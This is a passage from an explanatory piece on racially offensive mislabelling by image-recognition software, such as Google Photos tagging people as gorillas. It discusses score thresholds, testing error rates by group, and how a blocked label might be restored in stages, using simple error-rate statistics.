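Google said that it had found no evidence of systemic bias and that objects were mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images and thought the software might simply be inaccurate. She said it would take more rigorous tests to call it biased. Google published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the stricter setting helped or how many real guns it now misses.

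Abstaining when the score is low works only if the model gives its insulting mistakes lower scores than its correct labels. If Google's software gave Alciné's photos a higher score for "gorilla" than it gave many real gorillas, no threshold could have removed the mistake and kept most of the correct labels. The person detector doesn't have this problem because it uses different evidence.

An app can also set different thresholds for different ways of showing a label. When it automatically creates an album called "gorillas", users see the label without asking for it, as Alciné did. A wrong search result appears only when someone types the word. It is just as insulting, but fewer people will see it, so it does less expected harm and the threshold for search can be slightly lower.

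### Testing by group and restoring the label in stages

Testing a model separately on each group before release can stop a bad one from reaching the public, as internal testing did for Google's Nest camera, though it does not change the model. Twitter also tested its cropping software before launch, but users still found a problem. Deborah Raji, a specialist in computer vision at New York University's AI Now Institute, told Kayser-Bril in 2020 that companies were only beginning to set up formal processes for such tests. Engineers still learned of these failures mainly through complaints from outside.

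A useful test of the ape labels would include many photos of dark-skinned people in dim light, at a distance and with partly hidden faces. About 30,000 varied photos without an error would rule out an error rate above one in 10,000. A test of that size is too small to show that the label is safe for hundreds of millions of users, but large enough to reject a model that still often mislabels people.

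Google could gather the rest of the evidence by bringing the label back in stages. It could first run the label without showing it to anyone and count how often it was applied to photos in which the software also detected a person. This would miss people the detector failed to find, and checking the results by eye would raise privacy problems unless users had agreed to it. Outside testers could run their own photos through the same version and publish the error rates for each group.

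Google could then restore the label in search for volunteers who knew the risk and could report mistakes. If 10 million volunteers had 1,000 photos of people each, the trial would cover 10 billion photos. By the rule of three, a trial with no errors would exclude an error rate above 3 in 10 billion. If volunteers noticed and reported only one error in ten, a trial with no reports would exclude only rates above 3 in a billion. Photos from the same event also resemble each other, which would weaken the result further.

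No company is known to have tried this with an ape label. The trial would also expose some volunteers to the insult that the block prevents. Black users would be most at risk, and the trial would need their photos most. Google would have to decide in advance how many errors would end the trial, and given the harm that Mitchell describes, it might reasonably stop after one.
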